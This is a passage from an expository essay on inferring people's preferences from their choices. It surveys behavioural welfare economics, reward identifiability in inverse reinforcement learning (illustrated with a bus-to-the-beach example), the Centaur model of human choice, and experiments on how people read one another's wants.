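the two are practically identical. Someone who forgot about compounding would expect only $19 from the first. If he would pay up to $15 for the plain promise but only $12 for the other version, he may turn down the second at $13 and miss out on $2 of value. When prices vary evenly, his average loss is proportional to the square of the gap between his two valuations. The plain promise serves as the standard because understanding it doesn't require compound interest, and a quiz can show whether he understands compound interest.

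Some participants then took a lesson on the subject. They learned the material, said they were using it, and raised their valuations of the complicated investments, which people usually undervalue. The lesson worked if the error is ignorance or a tendency to undervalue such investments, but it produced no overall gain in welfare as measured by the gaps between valuations. The teaching improved people's knowledge, but only the lesson's motivational rhetoric changed their valuations, and it did so indiscriminately.

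For example, suppose two people would each pay $15 for the plain promise. Before the lesson, one would pay $12 for the compound version, and the other, who understands it, would pay $15. An enthusiastic teacher raises both amounts by $3. The first person now values the compound version correctly, but the second would overpay by $3. The squared gaps between what each person would pay for the two versions therefore add up to 9 both before and after the lesson.

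### Committing to a model of the decision

A ranking with gaps is frustrating for someone who has to act. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, compare welfare economics with and without a model of how people decide, and argue for having one. Their earlier paper *Categorize then choose* offers such a model, in which people sort the options into categories before choosing. A diner might rule out all the Mexican restaurants as a group and then compare the menus of the others. People who decide this way never show certain patterns of reversal, so observing one of those patterns would prove the model wrong.

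*Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* (Rees-Jones, 2024) reports that researchers increasingly model people's welfare and, separately, the forces that lead them to unwise decisions.

A model can tell preferences from mistakes well when the facts reveal the error. Kőszegi and Rabin consider a man who bets on a fair coin and pays less for a bet on heads after a run of heads, apparently because he thinks tails is due. If he cares only about the money, a model can recover both his false beliefs and his attitude to risk from his bets. An adviser can then replace the false beliefs with the true probability, 50%, and work out which bets would suit him. Because the coin is fair, the correction doesn't depend on anyone's view of what he ought to want.

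It is harder when nothing plays the part of the fair coin. Bernheim imagines that everybody agrees on a formula that predicts people's choices exactly. It uses two numbers for each option, s and u, and people choose the option with the highest s among those whose u is high enough. Here is a menu with invented numbers, where u must be at least 4:

| Dish | s | u |
|---|---|---|
| Soup | 9 | 5 |
| Curry | 4 | 9 |
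| Pie | 10 | 2 |

The formula predicts that the diner will choose the soup. Three economists agree about this and every other choice, but disagree about what s and u represent. The first thinks s measures how much a dish catches the eye and u how much the diner would enjoy it. If so, she settled for the most eye-catching dish that was good enough, and would have been better off with the curry. The second thinks s measures enjoyment and u measures how much a dish catches the eye. If so, she chose the best dish she had noticed, and would have been better off with the pie. The third thinks s and u are two conflicting sets of preferences.

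In other cases, different processes produce similar choices. Employees tend to keep the default pension contribution their employer sets. They may be putting off the paperwork, may not have noticed the default, or may take it as a target. An economist who commits to one of these explanations also has to say which decisions show what the employees really want. Carroll and colleagues assumed that people procrastinate, so they trusted only choices made well in advance.

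Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov instead calculated the welfare effects of different defaults under several assumptions about which choices to trust. Employees behave as if opting out of the default were extremely costly, while most of the explanations for this imply that the real cost is small. But only people who change their contribution bear the cost, and they tend to be those who behave as if it were low. Counting it in full or hardly at all therefore made surprisingly little difference to which default was best. Economists don't need to choose between models that recommend the same default, but they have to work through each model to find out whether the recommendations agree.

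### Thoma's defence

Infante and colleagues consider Bernheim and Rangel's method similar to purification, because it discards impaired choices and then respects only preferences that don't vary with context. Sugden made the same criticism in a 2018 book. In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2021) agrees with much of Sugden's case against purification but thinks it doesn't apply to Bernheim and Rangel's method.

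She argues that the purifiers face a dilemma. If hidden preferences are actual states of mind, then people who choose inconsistently must constantly be acting against their own better judgement, which is implausible. If they are only the preferences someone would have under ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what that person wants now. For example, someone who already knew everything might not want to read, but that doesn't justify taking books away from a person who wants to read now.

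Thoma proposes basing welfare on coarse desires, like those that explained her coffee and tea choices. This doesn't require assuming that there is a rational agent inside the person. With a snack, the desires might concern taste, price and health, and there is often no single correct way to combine them. If someone picks whichever of the chocolate and the banana is at eye level, each choice may be a reasonable way of weighing taste against health. The gap in Bernheim and Rangel's ranking then reflects either a real vagueness in what she wants or the observer's lack of evidence that either choice was a mistake. If she never picks the liquorice, wherever it is placed, her desires presumably count against it.

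This seems the best interpretation of the method, but inferring clear preferences from consistent choices is risky, because people can be consistently wrong. Bernheim and Taubinsky mention a man who likes oranges best, then bananas, then apples, but who always mistakes apples for oranges, so he picks apples over bananas every time. Unless the observer detects his mistake, the method will rank apples above bananas.

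On Thoma's interpretation, an economist may overrule people's choices when those people have misjudged how to achieve their own ends. But she asks why, if we defer to people even when they are wrong about what is good for them, we shouldn't also defer to them when they are wrong about how to get it.

On her account, the smoker could also accept some cigarettes and decline others without making a mistake, which neither the contented-smoker nor the lapsing-quitter model allows. Suppose the smoker accepts cigarettes with coffee, declines them with tea, and understands what she is doing both times. Then her desires for pleasure and for health may not determine whether she is better off smoking, and neither choice would be a mistake.

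## Whether inferred preferences hold in new situations

Suppose the smoker's employer moves her to an office with no coffee machine, and her sister emigrates. A friend who wants to treat her well now has to rely on preferences inferred from how she lived before. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer doesn't have this problem because he knows what she would do in every situation, but real observers have seen her in only a few. Their model's domain of validity, the range of situations in which they can rely on its inferred preferences, may be limited to those few.

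Three properties bear on this, and people often confuse them:

- Identifiability: unlimited data of the available kind, together with the stated assumptions, would fix the person's preferences uniquely.
- Recovery: if somebody simulates people with known preferences and feeds their choices to the method, it returns those preferences.
- Stability: the method attributes the same preferences to the same person in another task or at another time.

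A model can perfectly predict more data of the same kind and still lack all three properties. If two reward functions imply the same choices, observing more of those choices won't show which is correct. A method may predict simulated people's next moves well but infer indifference when they actually forgot. A model fitted separately to each task can predict every task well but infer different preferences each time. Having one property doesn't guarantee the others either. For example, a method that infers the same preferences for everyone, regardless of their choices, is perfectly stable but reveals nothing about what they actually prefer.

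### The bus to the beach

Economists and computer scientists separately worked out how to infer rewards from decisions that unfold over time. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and describe an obstacle they share. Let r(s,a) be a person's reward for taking action a in situation s, and let p(s′|s,a) be the probability that this action leads to situation s′. (Here p is no longer a planner.) A reward that comes one step later is worth only β times as much, where β is between 0 and 1. Now pick any number h(s) for each situation, and define

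r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ h(s′)p(s′|s,a) − h(s),

where the sum runs over all the situations s′ that might come next. Someone who maximises r_h makes exactly the same choices as someone who maximises r. She receives h(s′) in advance, discounted, for wherever she is heading, and loses it again when she gets there. These amounts cancel, so the long-run totals for all her actions shift by the same −h(s), and the differences between them stay as they were.

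Suppose a woman takes either the red bus or the blue bus on her days off. The red bus goes to the beach 80% of the time and the blue bus 20% of the time; otherwise they go into town. A day at the beach is worth 5 to her, a day in town and the rides themselves are worth 0, and β is 0.9. The red bus is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 5 = 3.6, and the blue bus is worth 0.9 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.9.

If we set h to 5 for the beach and 0 everywhere else, the reward for the beach falls to 5 − 5 = 0, while the reward for riding the red bus becomes 3.6 and for riding the blue bus 0.9. She now likes riding the buses and doesn't care where she ends up. If we set h to 10 for the beach, she hates the beach but loves the buses that go there. The last two columns show the total value of each bus, before and after the company swaps the two routes.

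| Account | Beach | Red ride | Blue ride | Totals before (red, blue) | Totals after (red, blue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach lover | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3.6, 0.9 | 0.9, 3.6 |
| Bus enthusiast | 0 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 3.6, 0.9 | 3.6, 0.9 |
| Beach hater | −5 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 3.6, 0.9 | 6.3, −1.8 |

If she is a Boltzmann chooser, she takes the red bus on 94% of days before the swap under all three accounts. Afterwards, the beach lover takes it on 6% of days, the bus enthusiast still on 94%, and the beach hater almost always. However long an observer watched her under the old timetable, he could not tell which of the three she was, or whether she would enjoy being driven to the beach.

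Rawat and Rust mention an even easier way to fit the data perfectly, which is to set the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often she takes it. The red bus then gets a reward of −0.07 and the blue bus −2.77. This adapts the contented-smoker model to someone whose choices are partly random.

### A second timetable

Watching her after the routes change would settle the matter, given some assumptions about the planner. Let x be how much more she likes riding the red bus than the blue one, and y how much more she likes the beach than the town. If she is a Boltzmann chooser, the observer can calculate the difference between the two totals from how often she takes each bus. Under the old timetable this gives

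x + 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.2) × y = x + 0.54y = 2.7,

which has infinitely many solutions, including all three accounts in the table. If she takes the red bus on only 6% of days after the swap, then

x − 0.54y = −2.7,

and the only solution to both equations is x = 0 and y = 5. She loves the beach and doesn't care about buses.

According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2021: observing someone in two environments identifies her rewards, up to a constant, if the transition probabilities differ enough. Some changes in the probabilities wouldn't help. If the company had only made both buses less likely to reach the beach, at 70% and 10%, the gap between them would still be 60 points, so the second equation would repeat the first.

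The calculation assumes that she plans ahead, that β is 0.9, that her choices follow a Boltzmann distribution, and that she knows where the buses go. If she instead always takes the better bus, the observer gets two inequalities instead of the equations. He can still conclude that she prefers the beach, but not by how much. He also could not distinguish her from her flipped version, who hates the beach, however many timetables he used. A second environment therefore removes the ambiguity about rewards only if the observer already knows how she plans.

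An assumption can also replace the missing observations. In a study of people who read fiction in instalments, Lee and colleagues assumed that giving up on a story had zero reward, which was enough to determine the other rewards. Rawat and Rust call such assumptions "far from innocuous", because a model with a wrong one still fits the observed behaviour perfectly but can make bad predictions about a new environment. For instance, an observer who assumes that nobody cares about buses in themselves sets x = 0 and gets y = 5 from the old timetable alone, even for the bus enthusiast.

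When the rewards are right, they can carry over to circumstances quite unlike the old ones. Fu and colleagues showed this in 2018 with a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to walk from an expert's example. When they disabled two of its legs, a version trained to imitate the expert failed completely. A version trained on inferred rewards, with the effects of the old body separated out, developed a way of crawling. (Their proof that the separation works requires that actions have certain outcomes and that rewards depend only on the situation, as they do for the beach lover.)

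Economists also infer preferences to predict what people would do in new situations. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that there is almost no historical evidence of what Danes would do if it were lower. Gillingham and colleagues inferred car owners' preferences from how they bought and traded cars under the high tax. They calculated that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher one on petrol, would make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions.

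Predicting what will happen in a new situation doesn't always require knowing people's preferences. Rawat and Rust accept that a model without preferences can predict the effects of some policies if past policies varied enough. They also cite proofs that certain predictions about new environments are the same for every reward function that fits the old data. But Gillingham and colleagues couldn't have used a model without preferences to determine whether the Danes would be better off.

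### What she thinks the buses do

The woman at the bus stop may not have heard that the routes have changed. She would then keep taking the red bus, and an observer who assumed she knew about the change would infer that she enjoys riding buses.

An observer who knows exactly what someone is trying to achieve may still be unable to predict their behaviour, because it also depends on their beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The AI knows how often each treatment leads to each combination of outcome and blood pressure. It then has to treat patients who also take a drug that improves their blood pressure. In one model of how the treatments work, treatment A succeeds with 20% of these patients and treatment B with 80%. In another, A succeeds with 80% and B with 40%.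 Both models fit everything the AI has observed, so an observer can't predict which treatment it will choose without knowing which model it believes.

Bellot and colleagues also work out exactly when an observer can rule out at least one decision. Roughly, this is easier if the newly imposed condition was already common in the old data. If nearly all the earlier patients had healthy blood pressure anyway, the drug would change little, so the observer could still draw some conclusions about the new situation from the old data.

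### Someone who is still finding out

A person may not yet know what she likes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention a film recommendation service whose user tries a range of genres before deciding that she enjoys thrillers most. The service has data on what she watches, but not on how much she enjoys it.

Suppose the service assumes only that the viewer's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero. It can then find her favourite genre by guessing that it's the one she watched last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from acting on these guesses is at most 1 more than her own total loss while she learns. But the service can't in general learn the rest of her preferences. A viewer who only watches thrillers might care for nothing else, or she might like every genre equally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, whatever the service guesses, its average error doesn't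 shrink to zero in at least one of these cases. If thrillers became unavailable, the service wouldn't know what to suggest.

Someone who keeps making mistakes is easier to read. If she settles into Boltzmann behaviour, the service can estimate her reward for each genre a as

R(a) = (1/k) × (ln n(a) − the average of ln n over all genres),

where n(a) is the share of her viewing that goes to genre a, and k measures how consistently she chooses. Suppose that she watches thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and westerns 10%, and that k is 1. The estimates are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96, so without thrillers the service should suggest a comedy. If her own estimates of what she likes improve fast enough, the average error in R shrinks towards zero, and watching her for a hundred times as long reduces it to roughly a tenth.

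The service needs to get k from somewhere else. If k is really 2, all the estimates are twice as large as they should be. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that people aren't perfect Boltzmann choosers, which would require knowing exactly how much every option is worth to them.

### Simulated people

Recovery is the easiest of the three properties to test, because the researcher can simulate users whose traits are already known. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) simulated users in a T-shaped maze. Each user sees an object near the start and must remember it to know which arm of the T to take, but the user's memory decays. From fewer than 100 observed steps, their method could infer how good a simulated user's memory was.

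The method recovered part of the user's planner rather than a preference. It started with the layout of the maze, the user's goal and the general form of the memory decay. If a user had turned left because she liked the left arm, the method would presumably have attributed the turn to forgetfulness.

To be convincing, a recovery test has to include simulated people who break the method's assumptions in ways that real people might. The observer who assumes that nobody cares about buses in themselves could test his method on a thousand simulated beach lovers. It would return a value of about 5 for the beach each time, which would look like perfect recovery. But it would also return about 5 for the beach if he tested it on a thousand simulated bus enthusiasts, none of whom cares about the beach.

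Experiments on language models fall between simulations and experiments on people, because a researcher can tell the models which priorities to follow. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) wrote instructions for 23 characters who differed in how much they valued their own earnings, a partner's earnings, equality and the environment. Three language models played each character in three games. Players pay into a shared fund in the public goods game, contribute to prevent a possible loss in the collective-risk game, and draw on a stock that can collapse in the shared-resource game. The models also answered a separate set of one-off questions about how to divide money or whether to pay for an environmental benefit.

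Abels and colleagues then inferred each character's priorities from its choices. Their planner allowed for choosing inconsistently, discounting the future, looking only one step ahead, repeating the last action and occasionally acting at random. The right-hand column shows the average inferred weight on the environment for characters meant to care only about the environment, so the intended weight is 1.

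| Setting | Correlation between intended and inferred priorities | Inferred weight on the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Collective-risk game | 0.92 | 0.985 |
| Public goods game | 0.89 | 0.879 |
| Shared-resource game | 0.87 | 0.423 |
| One-off questions | 0.83 | 0.945 |

The correlations are high in large part because some characters have extreme priorities. The average inferred weight on money in the games was 0.47 when the intended weight was a third and 0.48 when it was a half.

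A gap between the intended and inferred weights could mean that the method was wrong, or that the language model didn't behave as instructed. To test this, Abels and colleagues fixed the weights at their intended values and refitted only the planner. This made the predictions of new choices worse, so at least part of the gap seems to come from how the language models behaved. The test isn't conclusive, because wrong weights could also improve predictions by compensating for a mistake in the assumed planner. The shared-resource game may also be a poor test of concern for the environment. Taking less from the stock can increase a player's own earnings, so a greedy character and one who cares about the environment will sometimes do the same thing. Abels and colleagues say that their method doesn't uniquely separate preferences from decision-making.

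Stability was tested by using the model fitted in one game, unchanged, to predict choices in another. In most comparisons, it predicted the action correctly at least as often as a model that was given the character's intended priorities and assumed perfect play. The transferred model included the planner as well as the preferences, so its success isn't due to the preferences alone. But the preferences inferred in different games agreed with each other about as well as they agreed with the instructions, and sometimes better.

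Answers to the one-off questions were a worse guide to choices in the games, especially when the language models had no character to play. All three valued a partner's earnings about as much as their own when answering the questions, but gave those earnings almost no weight in every game. A reasonable preference model described each set of choices, but anyone relying on the answers would have expected far more generosity than the language models showed in the games.

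### The same person in another task

*Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) found mixed evidence on whether people have a stable taste for risk. In the study, 1,507 adults completed 39 measures of risk-taking: questionnaires about their willingness to take risks, choices with money at stake, and questions about how often they did risky things in daily life. A group of 109 repeated all the measures six months later.

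Answers to the questionnaires correlated only weakly with choices about money. But the answers shared a common factor that was also related to real activities, including smoking, and people's scores on this factor were very similar six months later. An economist who infers a person's taste for risk from their gambles may therefore predict their next gamble well but learn little about how that person sees themselves, or perhaps about whether they smoke.

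Weak agreement between tasks doesn't prove that people lack a stable preference. The tasks may simply be noisy. If repeating each of two tasks gives a correlation of only 0.5 with the first attempt, then even if both tasks measure exactly the same trait, their results will correlate at about

√(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5.

An observed correlation of 0.4 would then be close to the highest possible. A fair test of stability has to compare the correlation between tasks with that maximum rather than with 1.

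Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) made such a comparison in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*. They had 291 people aged 8 to 30 do three learning tasks in one session, and fitted a model of learning from reward to each task. How randomly someone chose in one task helped to predict how randomly they chose in another, though significantly less well than the ceiling allowed. Neither learning rates, which measure how far a new result changes a person's expectations, nor forgetting rates showed any sign of carrying over between tasks. Some parameters rose with age in one task and fell in another.

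These parameters are part of the planner, but they also affect the inferred wants. In the film example, an observer who used a value of k from another task that was wrong for this one would misjudge how much more the woman likes thrillers than comedies. But a parameter can change between tasks even when the person's approach stays the same. Someone who sensibly learns fast when the payoffs keep changing, and slowly when they are only noisy, will have a different learning rate in each task.

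Cross-Centaur had small success at predicting people's choices in one task from their record in another. This is the best recent evidence that something about individuals carries over, though what carries over may be a habit rather than a preference.

### Centaur's reach

Centaur, the language model trained on human choices, does not infer anyone's preferences, so there are none to identify, recover or test for stability. Its predictions can still be tested in new situations. Binz and colleagues report that it predicted people's behavior well in experiments with a changed cover story or structure, and in some entirely new domains. In another test, Centaur took the role of a participant predicting what an opponent would do in an economic game. Like the participants in the original study, it predicted human opponents much better (64% correct) than artificial ones with matched statistics (35%).

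In the *Science* news story *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, O'Grady (2025) reports tests of Centaur by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, and the researchers could prompt it to respond in a millisecond. Bowers concluded that nobody can trust it to generalise beyond its training data. That conclusion is too broad for choices between gambles, which have little to do with remembering digits. But the tests do show that Centaur fails to match people in some situations, and a user can't tell which ones from its average score.

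Whether inferred preferences hold in new situations matters for one of the uses Binz suggests for Centaur, which is to try out experiments on it before running them on people. Musslick (2025) compares what a reliable simulated participant could do for psychology with what AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, did for chemistry. A simulated participant is most useful where there are no human data yet, which is also where there is least evidence that it behaves like a person.

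Centaur's prediction procedure makes it harder to judge whether the model would hold up in new situations. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026), which denies that models like Centaur are domain-general, explains that at each step Centaur receives the instructions and everything that has happened so far, then produces the next response. A good score could therefore come from understanding the task or from continuing a pattern in the person's earlier choices. Only understanding would help predict what someone does on the first morning of a new bus timetable. CORE, a newer and more accurate model, doesn't resolve this, because its test sessions came from experiments it had trained on.

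Psychologists use the two-step task to study whether people choose by habit or by planning. A participant's first choice usually leads to one place and occasionally to another, and she may or may not find a reward there. Suppose she is choosing between two buses, and the red one unexpectedly takes her into town, where she has a wonderful day. Someone acting from habit will take the red bus again, while someone who plans will take the blue one, because it usually goes to town. Most people use a mix of habit and planning.

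Centaur predicts choices in this task with a loss of 0.51 (using natural logarithms), and when it plays by itself it produces about the same mix of habit and planning as people do. But *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* points out that it has no explicit mechanism for predicting where a first choice is likely to lead. It may have learned a mechanism that nobody has located, or only what the choices of people who plan look like. These two possibilities would lead to different choices in a new enough version of the task.

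*Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, and argues that Centaur could probably model any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not the data came from people. The 64% and 35% figures don't refute this, since they describe a model that Binz and colleagues had already trained on human data. *Centaur: A model without a theory* makes a similar criticism in its title, though it values the collection of experiments used to train Centaur.

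The best answer to these critics is the original paper's demonstration that Centaur can help build a model people can read. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Binz and colleagues prompted another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. The proposed rule was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. On a measure of fit where lower is better, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5.

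They then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had missed. Each time, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So they replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, and the score improved to 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's. Unlike Centaur, the new model also has a parameter for how much a good expert counts against a majority, which researchers can estimate again when the same people choose a doctor.

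## Agreement with ordinary judgement and with the person modelled

People can dispute a model that they can understand. A shopper who is told that she follows the most reliable expert can say whether that is true, and so can her friends. This suggests two more criteria for a model of a person. It should attribute the preferences that people would ordinarily infer from the person's behaviour, and the person should accept its account of them, at least after thinking it over. These criteria can conflict. For example, the smoker's friends may all believe that she longs to quit while she insists that she is happy as she is.

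### What people see in one another

If a man turns red, shouts at someone and punches them, nearly everyone will conclude that he is angry. Most people would also agree that drunks are bad at carrying out long-term plans, and that someone who confides an intimate secret probably trusts the listener. Armstrong uses these examples to ask how people can know such things when behaviour alone doesn't reveal what someone wants. He answers that they rely on a normative assumption, which he calls β: if G and H are both human, G's model of H's preferences and rationality is informative about H's preferences and rationality.

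Armstrong's reason for β is that evolution reused the same mental machinery. People judge others with the machinery they use on themselves, and it is much the same from person to person. A woman, her brother and a stranger therefore tend to have similar views of her. β also explains why Armstrong wouldn't call H′ human, since nobody models another person as caring about the number on a wheel.

Ordinary judgement is clearer in some cases than in others. Almost everyone calls anchoring a bias. *Three anchorings* predicts that almost everyone would call it a preference if someone paid less for disgusting chocolate, but that people would disagree about the rude seller. *Normative assumptions*, another blog post, adds a version in which the seller insults the buyer in front of the whole world, so that paying less seems perfectly rational. It attributes these judgements to the stories people tell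 about themselves, in which a few large emotions, such as shame and joy, account for a great deal. On this account, people count an influence as a real preference if it is connected to one of these emotions, and dismiss small isolated influences as quirks. Neither post reports an experiment, but the predictions are plausible.

Armstrong adds that researchers often use β without acknowledging it, by choosing scenarios and adjusting a model until the simulated agent seems human. He doesn't object to this, provided they admit that they are projecting their own judgements onto the agent.

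### Alice and the doughnuts

Evans and colleagues openly used ordinary judgement as the standard for testing their model. In one of their examples, Alice sets off towards a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. The shop has a nearer branch, so her route is inefficient whichever lunch she wanted. Beth walks to the cafe by a longer route that avoids the shop. Both women discount hyperbolically, but only Beth foresees that she would give in if she passed it.

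In the first experiment, 120 people rated explanations of one of these walks. They had already seen the walker choose the cafe twice and knew she was familiar with the area. They gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice had given in to temptation and that Beth had avoided it.

In the second experiment, 31 people explained Alice's walk and 40 explained Beth's, this time without background. They now favoured false beliefs and ordinary tastes over temptation. One explanation was that Alice didn't know about the nearer branch, and another was that Beth was heading for a noodle shop and found it closed. The model's three most plausible explanations were the same as theirs.

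The third experiment tested what people infer about preferences. Fifty people saw someone eat doughnuts on two days and take the long route to the cafe on a third. A model without temptation implies that she prefers doughnuts, and can explain the long walk only as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gave a 59% probability that she prefers the cafe, and 54% of the participants said she prefers it.

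This match is weaker than it looks, because fifty people tossing coins would produce a majority at least that large about a third of the time. The two percentages also measure different things, since if every participant had been 59% confident in the cafe, all fifty would have chosen it. Still, the experiment is good evidence that people don't simply count lunches, because if they did, nearly all of them would have said doughnuts.

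### Sweets and electric shocks

Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) ran a more thorough test in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*. They gave 85 students 47 cards each, and every card showed a choice somebody had made. For about half of the students, the choices were between bags of sweets, and they ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the chooser liked one particular sweet, X. For the rest, the choices were between sets of electric shocks, and they ranked the cards by how well the chooser seemed to tolerate shock X.

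Inverse decision-making means assuming a planner and working backwards from the choice to the wants. Jern and colleagues assumed a Boltzmann chooser for whom the value of a bag is the sum of the values of its contents. By Bayes's rule,

P(wants | choice) = P(choice | wants) × P(wants) / P(choice).

They compared this with two simpler models that each keep only one part of the formula. One uses the probability of the choice if X were the person's favourite. The other uses 1/P(choice), which measures how surprising the choice is overall. In their worked example, each sweet has a 60% chance of being worth 1 and a 40% chance of being worth 2, so before seeing any choice an observer expects X to be worth 1.40.

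| Choice | Expected value of X | Probability if X is the favourite | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and A over X and B | 1.40 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| X and A over B | 1.45 | 0.82 | 1.3 |
| X over A | 1.51 | 0.59 | 2.0 |
| X over both A and B | 1.56 | 0.42 | 3.0 |

The full formula puts these choices in a sensible order. The probability column ranks the last choice lowest, although that choice is the best evidence of a liking for X. The surprise column gives the first and third choices the same score, although the first reveals nothing about X because X was in both bags.

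A fourth model used up to ten features of each choice, such as the number of sweets in the chosen bag, with weights fitted to the students' answers. The next table shows how well each model's ranking correlated with the students' average ranking. The figures for the feature model come from cards not used to fit it.

| Model | Sweets | Shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse decision-making | 0.98 | 0.90 |
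| Surprise only | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Probability if X is the favourite | −0.51 | −0.28 |
| Features | 0.77 | 0.69 |

However, averages hide some disagreement. Jern and colleagues analysed shock rankings from 39 students. For 21 of them, a single feature fitted the rankings better than inverse decision-making did, and the best feature varied from student to student.

In another experiment, 30 people judged whether making the same choice repeatedly is stronger evidence of a liking than making it once. They thought it was, so they apparently don't expect others always to choose what they like best. If people always did, the first choice would already show what they liked best, and repeating it would add no evidence.

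Something like this ability appears early. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* cites evidence that children recognise by about 18 months that other people's preferences can differ from their own. *The Child as Econometrician* explains several findings about young children by assuming that they expect people to choose what they like best. Adults can also use cues other than the choice itself. *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* (Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues, 2024) notes that a fast decision suggests a strong preference and a slow one suggests doubt. These findings support Armstrong's claim that people share machinery for reading each other.

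### Shared judgement or shared projection

Jern and colleagues invented the choosers in the sweets experiment, so nobody in it liked X, and Alice and Beth are also fictional. These experiments therefore measure how well a model agrees with people's judgements, but can't show that the model or the people are right about what somebody wants. Evans and colleagues themselves call for alternatives to human judgement as a standard.

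People may agree because they make the same mistake. *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning* reviews evidence that people project their own values and preferences onto others, and tend to keep doing so even when the evidence points the other way. Jern and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which people's attitudes to political candidates influenced their guesses about what other voters thought, even voters who had chosen differently. Most people also have feelings about cigarettes that they could project onto others. The sweets experiment avoided this problem by showing each sweet as a coloured rectangle, so the students had no preferences of their own to project.

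Shared starting opinions matter especially for the smoker, because the contented-smoker and lapsing-quitter models predict the same behaviour. By Bayes's rule, a friend who starts out 80% confident that she is a lapsing quitter rather than a contented smoker will still be 80% confident after watching her for twenty years. If all her friends agree, they agree because they started with similar opinions.

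Those opinions may still be well founded. A friend who has smoked knows something about what it is like to want a cigarette and wish one didn't, and without other evidence it is reasonable to assume that other people are like oneself. But if the friends agree because their minds work the same way, their agreement is less evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be. β also doesn't specify whose judgement to use when groups disagree, as Americans and Indians did in Miller's study. Armstrong accepts that such judgements vary between cultures and individuals, and even within one person.

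Ordinary judgement therefore counts heavily against the inverted and flipped models, which hardly anyone in any culture would accept. Charity, as a philosophical constraint on interpretation, already counted against them. Ordinary judgement helps much less in choosing between the contented-smoker and lapsing-quitter models, because sensible people who know the smoker might disagree.

### How a person wants to be modelled

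Someone who says that she likes dancing and that she likes the taste of sugar is describing herself in two ways. The first treats her day as made up of activities, such as dancing and taking the bus, and the second treats it as made up of momentary sensations. Steiner considers both reasonable, but adds that the speaker would have a firm view about how to combine them, namely that she shouldn't give up dancing to stay at home and eat sugar. That view is a meta-preference, a preference about how others should infer, rank or correct her preferences.

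Steiner argues that software for learning what people want should model them as they want to be modelled. Few people would ask for the most detailed model possible, since it could imply that they wanted whatever they did, or that they want to obey the laws of physics.

They might also ask for caution. Suppose that software has ten models of a diner's tastes. Nine of them rate an unfamiliar meal at 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it at 1,000 out of 10. The average is

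(9 × 2 + 1,000) / 10 = 101.8,

so software that maximises the average will order this meal even if all ten models rate another dish at 9. Averaging would make sense if one of the models were the true one and nobody knew which. Steiner denies that there is a true one, and would give the pessimistic models more weight because that is how many people would want software to treat them.

Like other preferences, meta-preferences cover a limited range of cases and can conflict. Software also needs some way of modelling people before it can learn how they want to be modelled, so the result depends partly on that initial method.

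### Rules against choices

Economists have tested whether people endorse the standard axioms of consistency when their own choices violate them. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 people, mostly students, whether they would rather let a rule choose between lotteries for them or choose for themselves. Six of the rules were standard axioms, including transitivity and the contraction property, and another six were their opposites, such as a rule that someone who takes A over B and B over C should get C instead of A. Participants accepted the standard rules about 85% of the time and the opposites about 10%.

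They then chose among lotteries designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. People who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, and people who had declined it broke it 24% of the time, so wanting to follow a rule didn't help people follow it. When someone's choices broke a rule she had accepted, the researchers showed her the rule and the choices together. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither. Any decision could determine what she was paid.

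The table includes a shorter online version with 500 people, which tested only independence, the axiom that Allais's pair of choices violates. (Rows fall short of 100% because some people made other changes.)

| Rule in conflict with choices | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All standard rules | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Contraction property | 78% | 2% | 19% |
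| Dominance | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All opposite rules | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck call a choice a mistake if the person would change it once she understood that it conflicted with an axiom. By this standard, nearly half of the axiom violations in their experiment were mistakes, much like the one Savage said he had made. Unlike the economists who purify preferences, Nielsen and Rehbeck let each participant decide what needed correcting.

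The opposite rules show how far to trust those decisions. In the laboratory, participants changed their choices to fit an absurd rule 20% of the time, so some of the 47% probably reflects deference to rules in general. Online participants revised their choices to fit the absurd rule as often as the sensible one, so their revisions reveal almost nothing about which rule they endorse.

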